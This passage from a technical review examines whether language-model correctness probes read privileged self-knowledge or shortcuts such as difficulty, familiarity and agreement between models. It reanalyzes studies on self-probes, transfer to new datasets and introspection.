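Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison with fine-tuned models instead of probes. They had Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and graded the answers. They fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 grades to output "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would answer a question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

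Without seeing the answer, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The two accuracies are weak evidence for this, and the AUROCs are more informative. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would be about as accurate as either model.

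| Predictor | Model it predicts | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Without the answer, Qwen is the better predictor of both models. Its greater skill could hide a small self-advantage, but averaging the self-predictions and the cross-predictions separately removes this effect, because each model is the predictor once in each average. The self-predictions average 0.755 and the cross-predictions about 0.743. The same calculation gives Qwen2.5-7B a self-advantage of 0.009 when paired with Llama3.1-8B and 0.005 when paired with Qwen3-8B. All three differences favor self-prediction, but they are no larger than the noise. Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself has an AUROC of 0.719 in one of the paper's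 tables and 0.730 in another.

A predictor that sees the answer can compare it with its own answer to the question. This favors the model with better question-answering accuracy, and Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly. Qwen's AUROC for predicting whether Llama's answers are correct rises from 0.753 to 0.875 when it sees those answers, while Llama's AUROC for its own answers rises only from 0.747 to 0.788. The effect is even clearer within one model family, where Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy and Gemma3-27B judged the same answers with 83.1%.

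Greater knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. With the answer visible, the cross-predictions average 0.830 and the self-predictions 0.813, even though averaging cancels the difference in strength between the models. A likely reason is that a model that favors a wrong answer will also tend to rate it as correct, whereas another model may not share the mistake. A second model can therefore judge an answer better even if the first has some private information.

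Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. With answers visible, this general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU, compared with 0.825 for eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's grades. Some of that gain comes from judging answers better, but the general predictor also did better without seeing the answer, with an AUROC of 0.781 for Llama3.1-8B, up from 0.735. With answers visible, it also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, a model left out of its training, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own grades (0.876 against 0.853). Different models evidently find many of the same questions hard, so one model's grades help to predict another's.

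These results are better evidence about how to build a good predictor than about hidden states. Fine-tuning changes the states, and the prompt requests a prediction of whether a model will succeed instead of an answer to the question. Llama's hidden states just before it answers could therefore contain private information that this experiment didn't measure.

### Probes on a model that only reads

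External probes can also work well when they read a finished answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had an "observer" model read a document, a question and another model's response. They averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response and trained a logistic regression on them to detect claims that the document didn't support. On 2,700 RAGTruth responses from six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 for four observers. When the same observers were asked whether the response contained unsupported claims, their AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728.

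A probe can therefore detect many unsupported claims without access to the states of the model that wrote them. Part of the score may come from recognizing which model wrote the response, since GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and some weaker models did so in more than half. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train self-probes on the same responses, so their results can't show whether using that model's states would have improved detection.

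### Self-probes and external probes on the same questions

Ashuach and colleagues made the comparison with pre-answer probes. They used hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to predict each model's own correctness and that of the other two. A fourth model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns text into vectors and served only as a source of hidden states. The questions came from three factual datasets, Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and two mathematical ones, MATH and GSM1K. They averaged each probe's AUROC over the layers, then subtracted the best external probe's score from the self-probe's.

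On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage over external probes. On the factual questions, Gemma's self-probes scored 0.017 to 0.021 higher, while the difference for Llama and Qwen ranged from −0.012 to 0.002. In mathematics, the external probes did as well or slightly better for all three models.

Gemma's lead is hard to interpret because its states were also unusually good at predicting the other two models. Ashuach and colleagues count Gemma as the best external source in seven of the nine factual settings. Gemma predicts another model in only six of those settings, so the count apparently includes the three in which it predicts itself. Gemma's states may represent question difficulty better than the other models' states do. Or all three models may have private information about their own likely success, and Gemma's may be a good enough substitute for the others'.

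### The agreement confound

That substitution is possible because models tend to get the same questions right. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 83% of HotpotQA questions, 80% of TriviaQA, 77% of Mintaka, 82% of GSM1K and 72% of MATH. If Gemma and Llama match in this way on 80% of questions, someone who knows only whether Gemma was right can predict the same result for Llama, and will be correct on that 80% and wrong on the other 20%.

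An external probe could use the same method. If Gemma's hidden states indicate whether Gemma will succeed, a probe trained on them can predict Llama's successes fairly well without any information about Llama. To remove this advantage, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but trained them on all the questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict whether Gemma will succeed and reverse the prediction, which would be right for Llama whenever the original was right for Gemma.

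The self-probe beat every external probe on disagreements in all nine factual settings. The last two columns of the table show approximate AUROCs on disagreements, derived from the published percentages. Rounding could make them off by about 0.02.

| Model and dataset | Self-advantage, all questions | Self-advantage, disagreements | Best external probe | Self-probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Mintaka | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
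| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, HotpotQA | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama, Mintaka | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | −0.012 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, Mintaka | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | −0.007 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

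The paper summarizes the advantage as "about 5%", which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. The percentage is

(self − external) / (1 − external),

or the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, for example, 0.034 divided by 0.50 is 6.8%. The average difference in AUROC is only 0.022, so the self-probe puts about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. Both kinds of probe are close to chance on these questions, although they score roughly 0.73 to 0.81 on the full factual sets.

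Averaging over layers understates the peak advantage. In the factual settings, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and then grew. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layer for each probe, it was between 0.030 and 0.081. They also repeated the layer-averaged comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, as an extra external source. Seven of the nine factual results remained statistically significant. None of the nine differences changed, so the larger model was never the best external source. The other two results probably lost significance because the analysis corrected for more comparisons.

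Grading errors may partly explain why all the scores are so low. If a grader makes independent mistakes on 3% of each model's answers, it creates false disagreements on nearly 6% of the questions where the models really agree. With an observed disagreement rate of 20%, about a quarter of the disagreements would then be false, and no probe could be expected to predict them.

In mathematics, the self-advantage on disagreements ranged from −0.060 to 0.012 and was never statistically significant. The GSM1K results are very imprecise because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. The MATH results are much better evidence, with at least 2,519 disagreements per pair. But the models wrote solutions of up to 2,048 tokens, and a probe that reads only the question can't detect a mistake made halfway through, so the result doesn't rule out private information that appears during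 the solution.

For Llama on MATH, the published percentages imply that both the self-probe and the best external probe scored about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Difficulty alone could cause this. Suppose Llama solves 70% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while another model solves 90% and 10%. If their successes are otherwise unrelated, Llama is right on only 21% of the easy problems where they disagree and on 79% of the hard ones. A probe that correctly gives easy problems a higher score then orders most of the pairs wrongly. So a score of 0.5 on disagreements doesn't always mean that a probe has learned nothing.

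### How an uninformative self-probe could win

Testing only on disagreements prevents the external probe from benefiting when the models agree, but it may also put the probe at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer half the questions correctly, they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them, and nothing in the text predicts success. B's hidden states contain a signal that correctly predicts B's success 60% of the time. An external probe trained on these states to predict A's success will learn to use this signal, because the models usually agree. Across all questions, the probe will be right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. On disagreements, it will be right only 40% of the time.

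Even if A's states contained no information, the self-probe would perform at chance on disagreements, with an AUROC of 0.5, which is still higher than the external probe's 0.4. A much weaker signal in B, right only about 52% of the time, would be enough to produce the average difference of 0.022.

Even under this explanation, the result would be evidence of model-specific information, because B's states would have to reveal B's success more clearly than A's states do. Ashuach and colleagues used every language model both as a target and as an external source, so at least some of their models would have to contain such information. But the measured advantage would combine the benefit of the target's information with the harm that the external model's information does to its own probe. If A and B had equally strong signals and nothing else contributed, each would account for half of the advantage.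 An advantage of 0.022 would then mean that the target's own signal raised its AUROC by only 0.011.

We can't tell from the published scores how much of the advantage comes from this reversal. Gemma on HotpotQA looks like a clear case, since the best external probe scores below chance and the self-probe scores about at chance. In most of the other settings, the external probe scores 0.5 or above, but it might have scored higher without the reversal.

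The embedding model provides the best evidence that reversal isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't answer questions, so a probe on it has no success of the model's own to detect, yet the self-probes beat that probe too. Ashuach and colleagues presumably scored it on disagreements between the other models, since it has no answers of its own. It is an imperfect control, however, because it is built on a Qwen language model and may retain some of that model's knowledge.

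Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions, which self-probes happen to handle better. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes get much worse and the self-probes keep an advantage. In the figures above, however, both kinds fall by roughly 0.2, and the external probes fall only about 0.02 further. Reversal would also produce a slightly larger fall for external probes. The pattern across layers fits either account, since a model's signal of its own success would probably develop in the same middle layers whether the model is the target or the external source.

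### Holding the other model's result fixed

A small change to the test would remove the reversal. A researcher can split all the questions, not just the disagreements, by whether B answered correctly, and then compare A's right answers with its wrong ones within each group. B's result is the same for every question in a group, so predicting it barely helps or hurts an external probe.

This also uses far more of the data. If each model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly and the two agree on 80% of them, there are 100 disagreements in each direction, which give 10,000 right–wrong pairs. The two groups together give 80,000 pairs. The researcher needs only the saved grades and probe scores.

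Gemma's better representation of difficulty could still hide a self-advantage in this version. The combined comparison used for text baselines addresses this problem. The researcher would build a baseline from the external probe's score and B's grade, then measure how much adding A's self-probe score improves its predictions. A clear improvement would show that A's states contain information that the external probe did not capture.

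Another option is to give each model its own probe. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, did this with five models that draw a box around an object described in words. In 1,224 cases where one model of a pair was right and the other was wrong about the same object, they checked whether the wrong model's probe gave the stronger warning, measuring each probe's warning relative to its warnings on other images. If the probes detected only the difficulty shared by the two models, this would happen half the time.

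A linear probe trained on 2,000 graded answers had an AUROC of 0.834 in the ordinary test, but it identified the model that was wrong in only 56.5% of these cases, and in 60.1% on a second set of images. Cui and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the other models' error scores, without using any grades for the model being tested. This probe identified the model that was wrong in 54.9% of the cases, nearly as often as the probe trained on the tested model's grades. The ordinary score therefore seems to come mostly from recognizing hard images.

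A detector designed by Cui and colleagues did better, at 63.4%. It uses the hidden state from just before the model writes its box to predict where the box will be, and treats a large difference between the predicted and written boxes as a warning. This suggests that hidden states can contain information about a particular model's errors that an ordinary correctness probe doesn't pick up. But some of that information may be visible in the written box, so the result shows only that the signal is specific to a model, not that it is private.

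### What the self-advantage might consist of

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage on factual questions comes from each model's attempt to retrieve the fact, but one of their controls points to a simpler explanation. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list. They then trained probes on the target model's states for this shortened text to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

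On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, these probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' AUROC gain over chance (0.5), and on Mintaka they kept 54%. The shortened text often leaves out what the question asks, so much of the original signal must depend on the question's subject rather than the particular fact it asks for. On GSM1K, where the nouns are things like savings accounts, the probes performed no better than chance.

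Models differ in their training data, so each will be familiar with somewhat different names. A self-probe could read its own model's familiarity directly, while an external probe would have to estimate it from another model's. That would produce a self-advantage on factual questions and little or none in mathematics, which is the pattern Ashuach and colleagues found. They didn't run the control on disagreements alone. If the self-advantage on disagreements persisted with only names and nouns, familiarity would be the likely source, and if it disappeared, the case for retrieval would be stronger.

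## Testing the probe on new datasets

People often defend a probe by showing that it also works on a dataset it never trained on, where the quirks of its training set can't help it. Seo and colleagues ran a milder version of this test by holding out whole domains. In a typical example, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on the grade-school problems in GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics set, as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. It concludes that the probe seems to read general properties of the hidden state instead of "dataset-specific surface cues".

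The argument is strongest when the new dataset is narrow. If every question has the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", with only the city changing, the format, question word and topic never vary, so they can't help a probe rank one question above another, even if it learned to use them in training. Any remaining shortcut would have to be a feature that predicts success on both datasets and that the hidden states encode in a similar way on both. If a text-only baseline trained on the same data fails on the new questions, the shortcut must also be a feature that the baseline missed.

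### Probes trained on trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado and colleagues tested pre-answer probes in this way on six models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets: the countries that cities are in, the birth years of notable people, Olympic gold medalists, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K.

Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. They average the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly, do the same for the rest, and subtract:

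w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong).

The probe scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the direction w. The layer was chosen using only trivia questions. Training on about 2,560 questions matched the results of training on all 48,540.

They compared the probe with two text-only baselines that take OpenAI's embedding of the question as input. One was a logistic regression and the other used boosted decision trees, which can learn more complicated patterns. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. These are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

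| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, decision trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the decision trees beat the probe for all six models. On the new factual questions, the probe beats the trees, which fit the trivia best and whose performance drops the most. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text baselines probably rely on spurious correlations, while the hidden states contain a genuine signal of the model's own competence.

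The general pattern of results holds, but the margins quoted in the paper's text don't match its table. The text says the probe beat the best baseline by 0.10 to 0.22 on notable people, but the table gives 0.06 to 0.12. The text also calls the probe the strongest method on medals, although for Qwen 2.5 7B the probe scored 0.586 and the text baseline 0.622. On simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

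The trivia-trained probes scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, but 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic. Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently therefore can't be the whole explanation for the low GSM8K scores. Familiarity might explain both results. Numbers like 5 and 2 are much more common in text than 531 and 955, whereas nearly all GSM8K problems are about ordinary things, like selling clips to friends, and their difficulty depends more on how the quantities relate. This is only a guess, but it fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that the nouns in a similar set of problems carried no signal.

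### "I don't know" answers

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", even though the examples in the prompt all gave definite answers. Cencerrado and colleagues graded these replies as wrong. The probe scored these questions lower than questions the models answered incorrectly, so it separates two groups with the same label. They conclude that the direction also captures confidence.

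A familiarity signal would produce the same pattern, since the steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues and by Brzezinka showed that familiarity can affect whether a model refuses. In the paper's examples from Mistral 7B on notable people, scores also seem to follow fame more closely than correctness, though the paper lists only eight cases. The highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the highest-scoring wrong answers were also about famous people, A. A. Milne and Kazimir Malevich. Right answers about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith were among the lowest-scoring.

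### Shortcuts that transfer too

A probe that works on a new dataset can't be relying only on quirks of its training set, but it could still be relying on popularity, difficulty or length, which predict correctness in many datasets. In the cities test, only the city's name changes, so a probe that had learned from trivia to associate familiar names with right answers could also do well there. Length could help a probe transfer between two mathematics datasets, because Althoubi found that longer responses to open-ended problems are more often wrong.

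Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, provide direct evidence that a predictor's ability to detect difficult problems transfers to new datasets. They had two models write programs and trained several kinds of predictor, including hidden-state probes, to tell which programs would pass their tests. They then tested how well the predictors transferred between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The predictors transferred fairly well, but largely by identifying problems that the model tends to fail, and they had limited ability to rank programs written for the same problem. The study also asked each model whether a program was correct and tried to predict whether its answer was right. None of these predictors transferred reliably between the two benchmarks.

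The text-only baseline has to be tested on the new dataset along with the probe. If both keep their scores, the probe may be using something any reader could see. The result is harder to interpret when the probe transfers and the baseline doesn't, as in *No Answer Needed*. Cencerrado and colleagues infer too much from this when they conclude that the signal is absent from the "surface semantics of the question alone". Anyone can see that 531 times 955 is harder than 5 plus 2, yet their text baselines scored below 0.5 on arithmetic, presumably because they were trained on trivia and had learned nothing about multiplication. A baseline trained on arithmetic questions would probably do very well.

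A better interpretation is that the hidden states represent something like difficulty or familiarity similarly across subjects, while the embeddings don't. This consistency makes the probe more useful, but it isn't evidence of privileged information.

The type of classifier may also matter. The probe used a difference of averages, and the baselines used methods that fit the training data more closely. Since the decision trees transferred worse than the logistic regression on nearly every set, a difference of averages computed on the embeddings might have transferred better than either. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the probe's advantage comes from the hidden states.

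### When a probe fails on new data

A probe that fails to transfer to a new dataset did not necessarily rely on a shortcut. Orgad and colleagues tested how well post-answer probes transfer between ten datasets covering factual questions, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. With Mistral-7b-instruct, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.92 on both mathematics and Winobias, a set of sentences about people in different professions. On datasets they were not trained on, most probes still scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simple measure of the model's confidence, the lowest score it gave to any token in its answer. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

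Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill. If so, a probe could read a real signal in one task and still fail on another. But their results could also mean that each probe learned a different shortcut. In Winobias, the model has to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, and models often get this wrong when the answer goes against a gender stereotype. A probe could score well on Winobias by recognizing sentences that go against a stereotype, but this wouldn't help it on trivia questions.

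Orgad and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUROC, so a probe that put 65% of pairs in the wrong order would score 0.65. This is reasonable when looking for shared structure, but someone using the probe on new questions wouldn't know to reverse its rankings. They also used the model's own confidence as the baseline, rather than the text, so a probe that only matches the baseline may still be reading the model's self-knowledge.

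In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. New probes trained on each of those datasets worked much better, so the models' states contained a usable signal. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the probe's direction rather than to a missing signal.

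That description of the signal is right, but it doesn't establish what the signal is. Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the datasets, and HaluEval's wrong answers are easy to recognize by their wording. A shortcut would also produce scores below 0.5 if it reversed between datasets, as it would if, for instance, cautious wording were typical of true answers in one dataset and false answers in another.

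Their best evidence for something shared across datasets comes from training a probe on three datasets at once and testing it on a fourth. This raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least 1 billion parameters, all of them instruction-tuned. Joint training discourages a probe from using a feature that helps on only one dataset, but the probe can still use shortcuts common to all three.

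If shortcuts cause the losses, removing them before training should help. Bhandari, M R and colleagues tried this with three small models in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether that word matched the grade. They balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so the answer's length or style alone couldn't predict the label.

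For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe did slightly better than the new one on TriviaQA (0.769 against 0.759), but the new probe did much better on PopQA (0.653 against 0.541). Across the three models, the new probe scored higher in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets. Bhandari and colleagues think this supports the idea that shortcuts raise scores on the training dataset but fail elsewhere. They acknowledge that the two probes also read different tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

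Balancing also doesn't remove the shortcuts for the kind of probe they used. Suppose 70% of right answers are short and 70% of wrong answers are long. A probe could predict a match whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long answer comes with "False", and it would be right 70% of the time. A small neural network like theirs can learn this rule. The result shows that their probe transfers better, but not that avoiding shortcuts is the reason.

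### Running the test

1. **Choose the new dataset to break a particular shortcut.** A second collection of trivia will have much the same mix of famous and obscure subjects as the first. A set of questions about equally famous people is a better test for a probe that may be reading popularity.
2. **Train the probe and the text-only baseline on the first dataset.** Use the same type of classifier for both. Choose the layer and all other settings there, then change nothing, including any rescaling of the inputs.
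3. **Test both on unseen questions from each dataset and compare the losses.** The share of the signal that survives is (new AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5). For Mistral 7B, moving from trivia to notable people took the probe from 0.796 to 0.760 and the logistic text baseline from 0.846 to 0.673, so the probe kept 88% of its signal and the baseline 50%. Report the scores too, because a weak predictor can keep all of a very small signal.
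4. **Train both again on the new dataset.** This shows how well each can do there. Mistral's trivia-trained probe scored 0.880 on cities, higher than on trivia, so some datasets are simply easier to predict. If the new text baseline matches the transferred probe, the probe's advantage was in carrying the information across, and the text contained enough to predict correctness equally well.
5. **Control for features that mean the same thing everywhere.** Page views, question length and predicted answer length are good candidates. Measure how much the transferred probe's score adds to them on the new dataset. For a post-answer probe, also run the within-question test.
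6. **Set a new cut-off before using the probe to make decisions.** Ministral 8B's trivia-trained probe ranked city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but with the cut-off chosen on trivia its accuracy was only 50.0%. A probe trained on cities reached 77.4%. The same problem may explain some of the failed transfers that Kazei reports for Qwen and Gemma, since those results measure accuracy and a badly placed cut-off can hide a good ranking.

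## From a predictive signal to the claim that a model knows

Researchers could agree that a probe beats its text-only baselines, separates right from wrong answers to the same question, and works on new datasets, yet still disagree about whether the model knows when it is wrong.

Some researchers think that models know things their answers often fail to show. Orgad and colleagues' probe could pick out the right answer from a model's samples even when the model showed no preference for it, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models' predictions of their own success carried some information specific to each model. Others think that probes mostly read clues available without access to the model's internals, or detect that the model is recalling something, whether true or not. In support of this view, small text encoders also score highly, and probes largely miss errors driven by association.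 A third group accepts that hidden states hold a little privileged information, as results on questions where models disagree suggest, but denies that this amounts to self-knowledge.

Better experiments could settle which of the four claims from the first section the evidence supports, but the rest of the dispute depends on what "self-knowledge" means.

### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for showing that a model introspects. One is privileged access, which requires the model's report about its internal state to depend on something that can't be inferred from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which requires the model to represent something about its own states instead of merely using them. For example, a model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, but that wouldn't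 count as introspection.

The distinction between first-order and second-order information also applies to correctness. When a model names a capital city, its hidden states may support that answer strongly or weakly. The strength of that support is first-order information about the question. A representation with the content "I am guessing" would be second-order. Both could predict errors equally well, so a high AUROC can't show which one a probe reads.

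Singh and colleagues tested the privileged-access condition on an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. Li Ji-An's group ran sentences about everyday moral behavior through a model, found the direction along which its hidden states varied most, and gave each sentence one of two labels based on its position along that direction. Given labelled examples in a prompt, the model predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance, which looked like evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

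But simple classifiers using only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them, matched or beat the model's own predictions when trained on the same number of examples. In another version of the experiment, the labels came from a probe trained to detect moral violations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training that probe, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

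They found something similar in a study of conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, such as a prompt that gives Rome as the capital of France. Llama 3 70B had to predict which of three levels an internal measure of each belief fell into. It was 46% accurate for the remembered answer and 54% for the one in the prompt. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of the two names, "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 55%. This shows that the labels can be predicted from the input. It isn't a fair comparison of ability, because the classifier apparently had many more training examples than the 30 in the model's prompt.

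The control has a weakness, because the embeddings come from the model being tested. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect how common a name is, and a model's embeddings could encode how common the name was in that model's training data. Embeddings from another model would make a stricter test.

Because the text and the model's weights determine the hidden states, any definition of privileged access also has to limit the outside reader's resources. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore have to beat both text baselines that use little computation and external probes on models of about the same size.

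A signal that is certainly internal can still be less specific than it looks. Earlier work found that models can sometimes report when a researcher adds a vector to their hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often gave the same report when a prompt merely told them to be obsessed with a topic, such as olives. The models seem to detect that something is unusual but not what it is. A correctness probe that reads general unfamiliarity would have the same limitation.

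Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would help identify second-order computation, though they offer no direct test for it. For correctness, a signal representing that the model is probably wrong should appear across different kinds of failure, and the model should use it to hedge or abstain. The signal should also be separable from the cue that normally triggers it. It should be absent when the model knows a fact about an obscure person, and present when the model doesn't know one about a celebrity.

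This is a demanding standard, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether introspection requires it. On some accounts, people find out what they believe about a subject just by thinking about the subject. A model could have self-knowledge of that kind without representing its own states.

### Models that predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. For example, they might ask a model how it would continue a sentence, then ask in a separate conversation what the second character of its continuation would be. They fine-tuned the model on many such examples and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If everything useful is in the training examples, the second model should predict the first model's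 behavior as well as the first model does.

Greater ability can't explain why each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

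Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. Afterward, its predictions of its own behavior matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

The advantage has limits. Models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user's hints or doubts, slightly below GPT-4o's 76.5%.

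As with self-probes, similarity alone could explain the advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity in 21 open models. They asked the models questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible. Repeating Binder's experiment with a very similar model as the second model would be a good test of whether similarity explains the advantage.

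Singh and colleagues reply differently, using a mechanism that Binder and colleagues themselves suggest. A model could work out internally what it would say and then read off the second character. This would be privileged access, but the model would only be using its ordinary process of answering, without representing that process.

Simulation has a more basic limitation when a model has to predict correctness. A perfect simulation of its own answer lets the model work out the answer's second character, but not whether the answer is true, because that depends on the world. Binder and colleagues note this difference and suggest that a model might instead convert the probability of its simulated answer into a statement of confidence, which would help only as far as its confidence is justified.

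They also propose that success on very different questions would be evidence of introspection, since links between question features and correctness are unlikely to carry over. The transfer results in the previous section make this less convincing, because shortcuts can carry over too. The comparison with another model is the better test. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still described privileged access as debated.

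### What the model would judge correct

Correctness labels group a model's confident mistakes with its wrong guesses, and its lucky guesses with its knowledge. But someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't feel as though they are guessing, and their state is much closer to that of someone who knows the capital is Canberra.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It is confident in 600, of which 540 are right, and guesses the other 400, of which 100 are right. A probe that detected confidence perfectly would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.84, but it would rate the 60 confident mistakes as highly as the 540 confident correct answers. To catch those mistakes, a probe would need information that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

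Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether a probe follows correctness or the model's own judgment by finding answers where the two conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film role. Lu sampled eight answers per question and kept one right and one wrong answer where both existed. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pair only if the model gave either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 70% for both answers. The probes used hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the model received the request to judge it.

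A probe that reads correctness should score right answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it endorsed, while a probe that reads the model's judgment should do the opposite. Lu built a difference-of-averages probe, like the one in *No Answer Needed*, without using any information about the model's judgments. When trained on one subject and tested on the other, the probe scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests, with AUROCs for that ordering between 0.567 and 0.874.

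Lu then separated the two influences. If A stands for right and endorsed answers, B for right and rejected, C for wrong and endorsed, and D for wrong and rejected, with μ the average hidden state of each group, the two directions are

judgment = [(μ(A) − μ(B)) + (μ(C) − μ(D))] / 2

correctness = [(μ(A) − μ(C)) + (μ(B) − μ(D))] / 2.

The table gives the AUROC of each direction for predicting what it is named after, using only the conflicting answers.

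| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Judgment | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | math | films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films | math | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | math | films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films | math | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | math | films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films | math | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | math | films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
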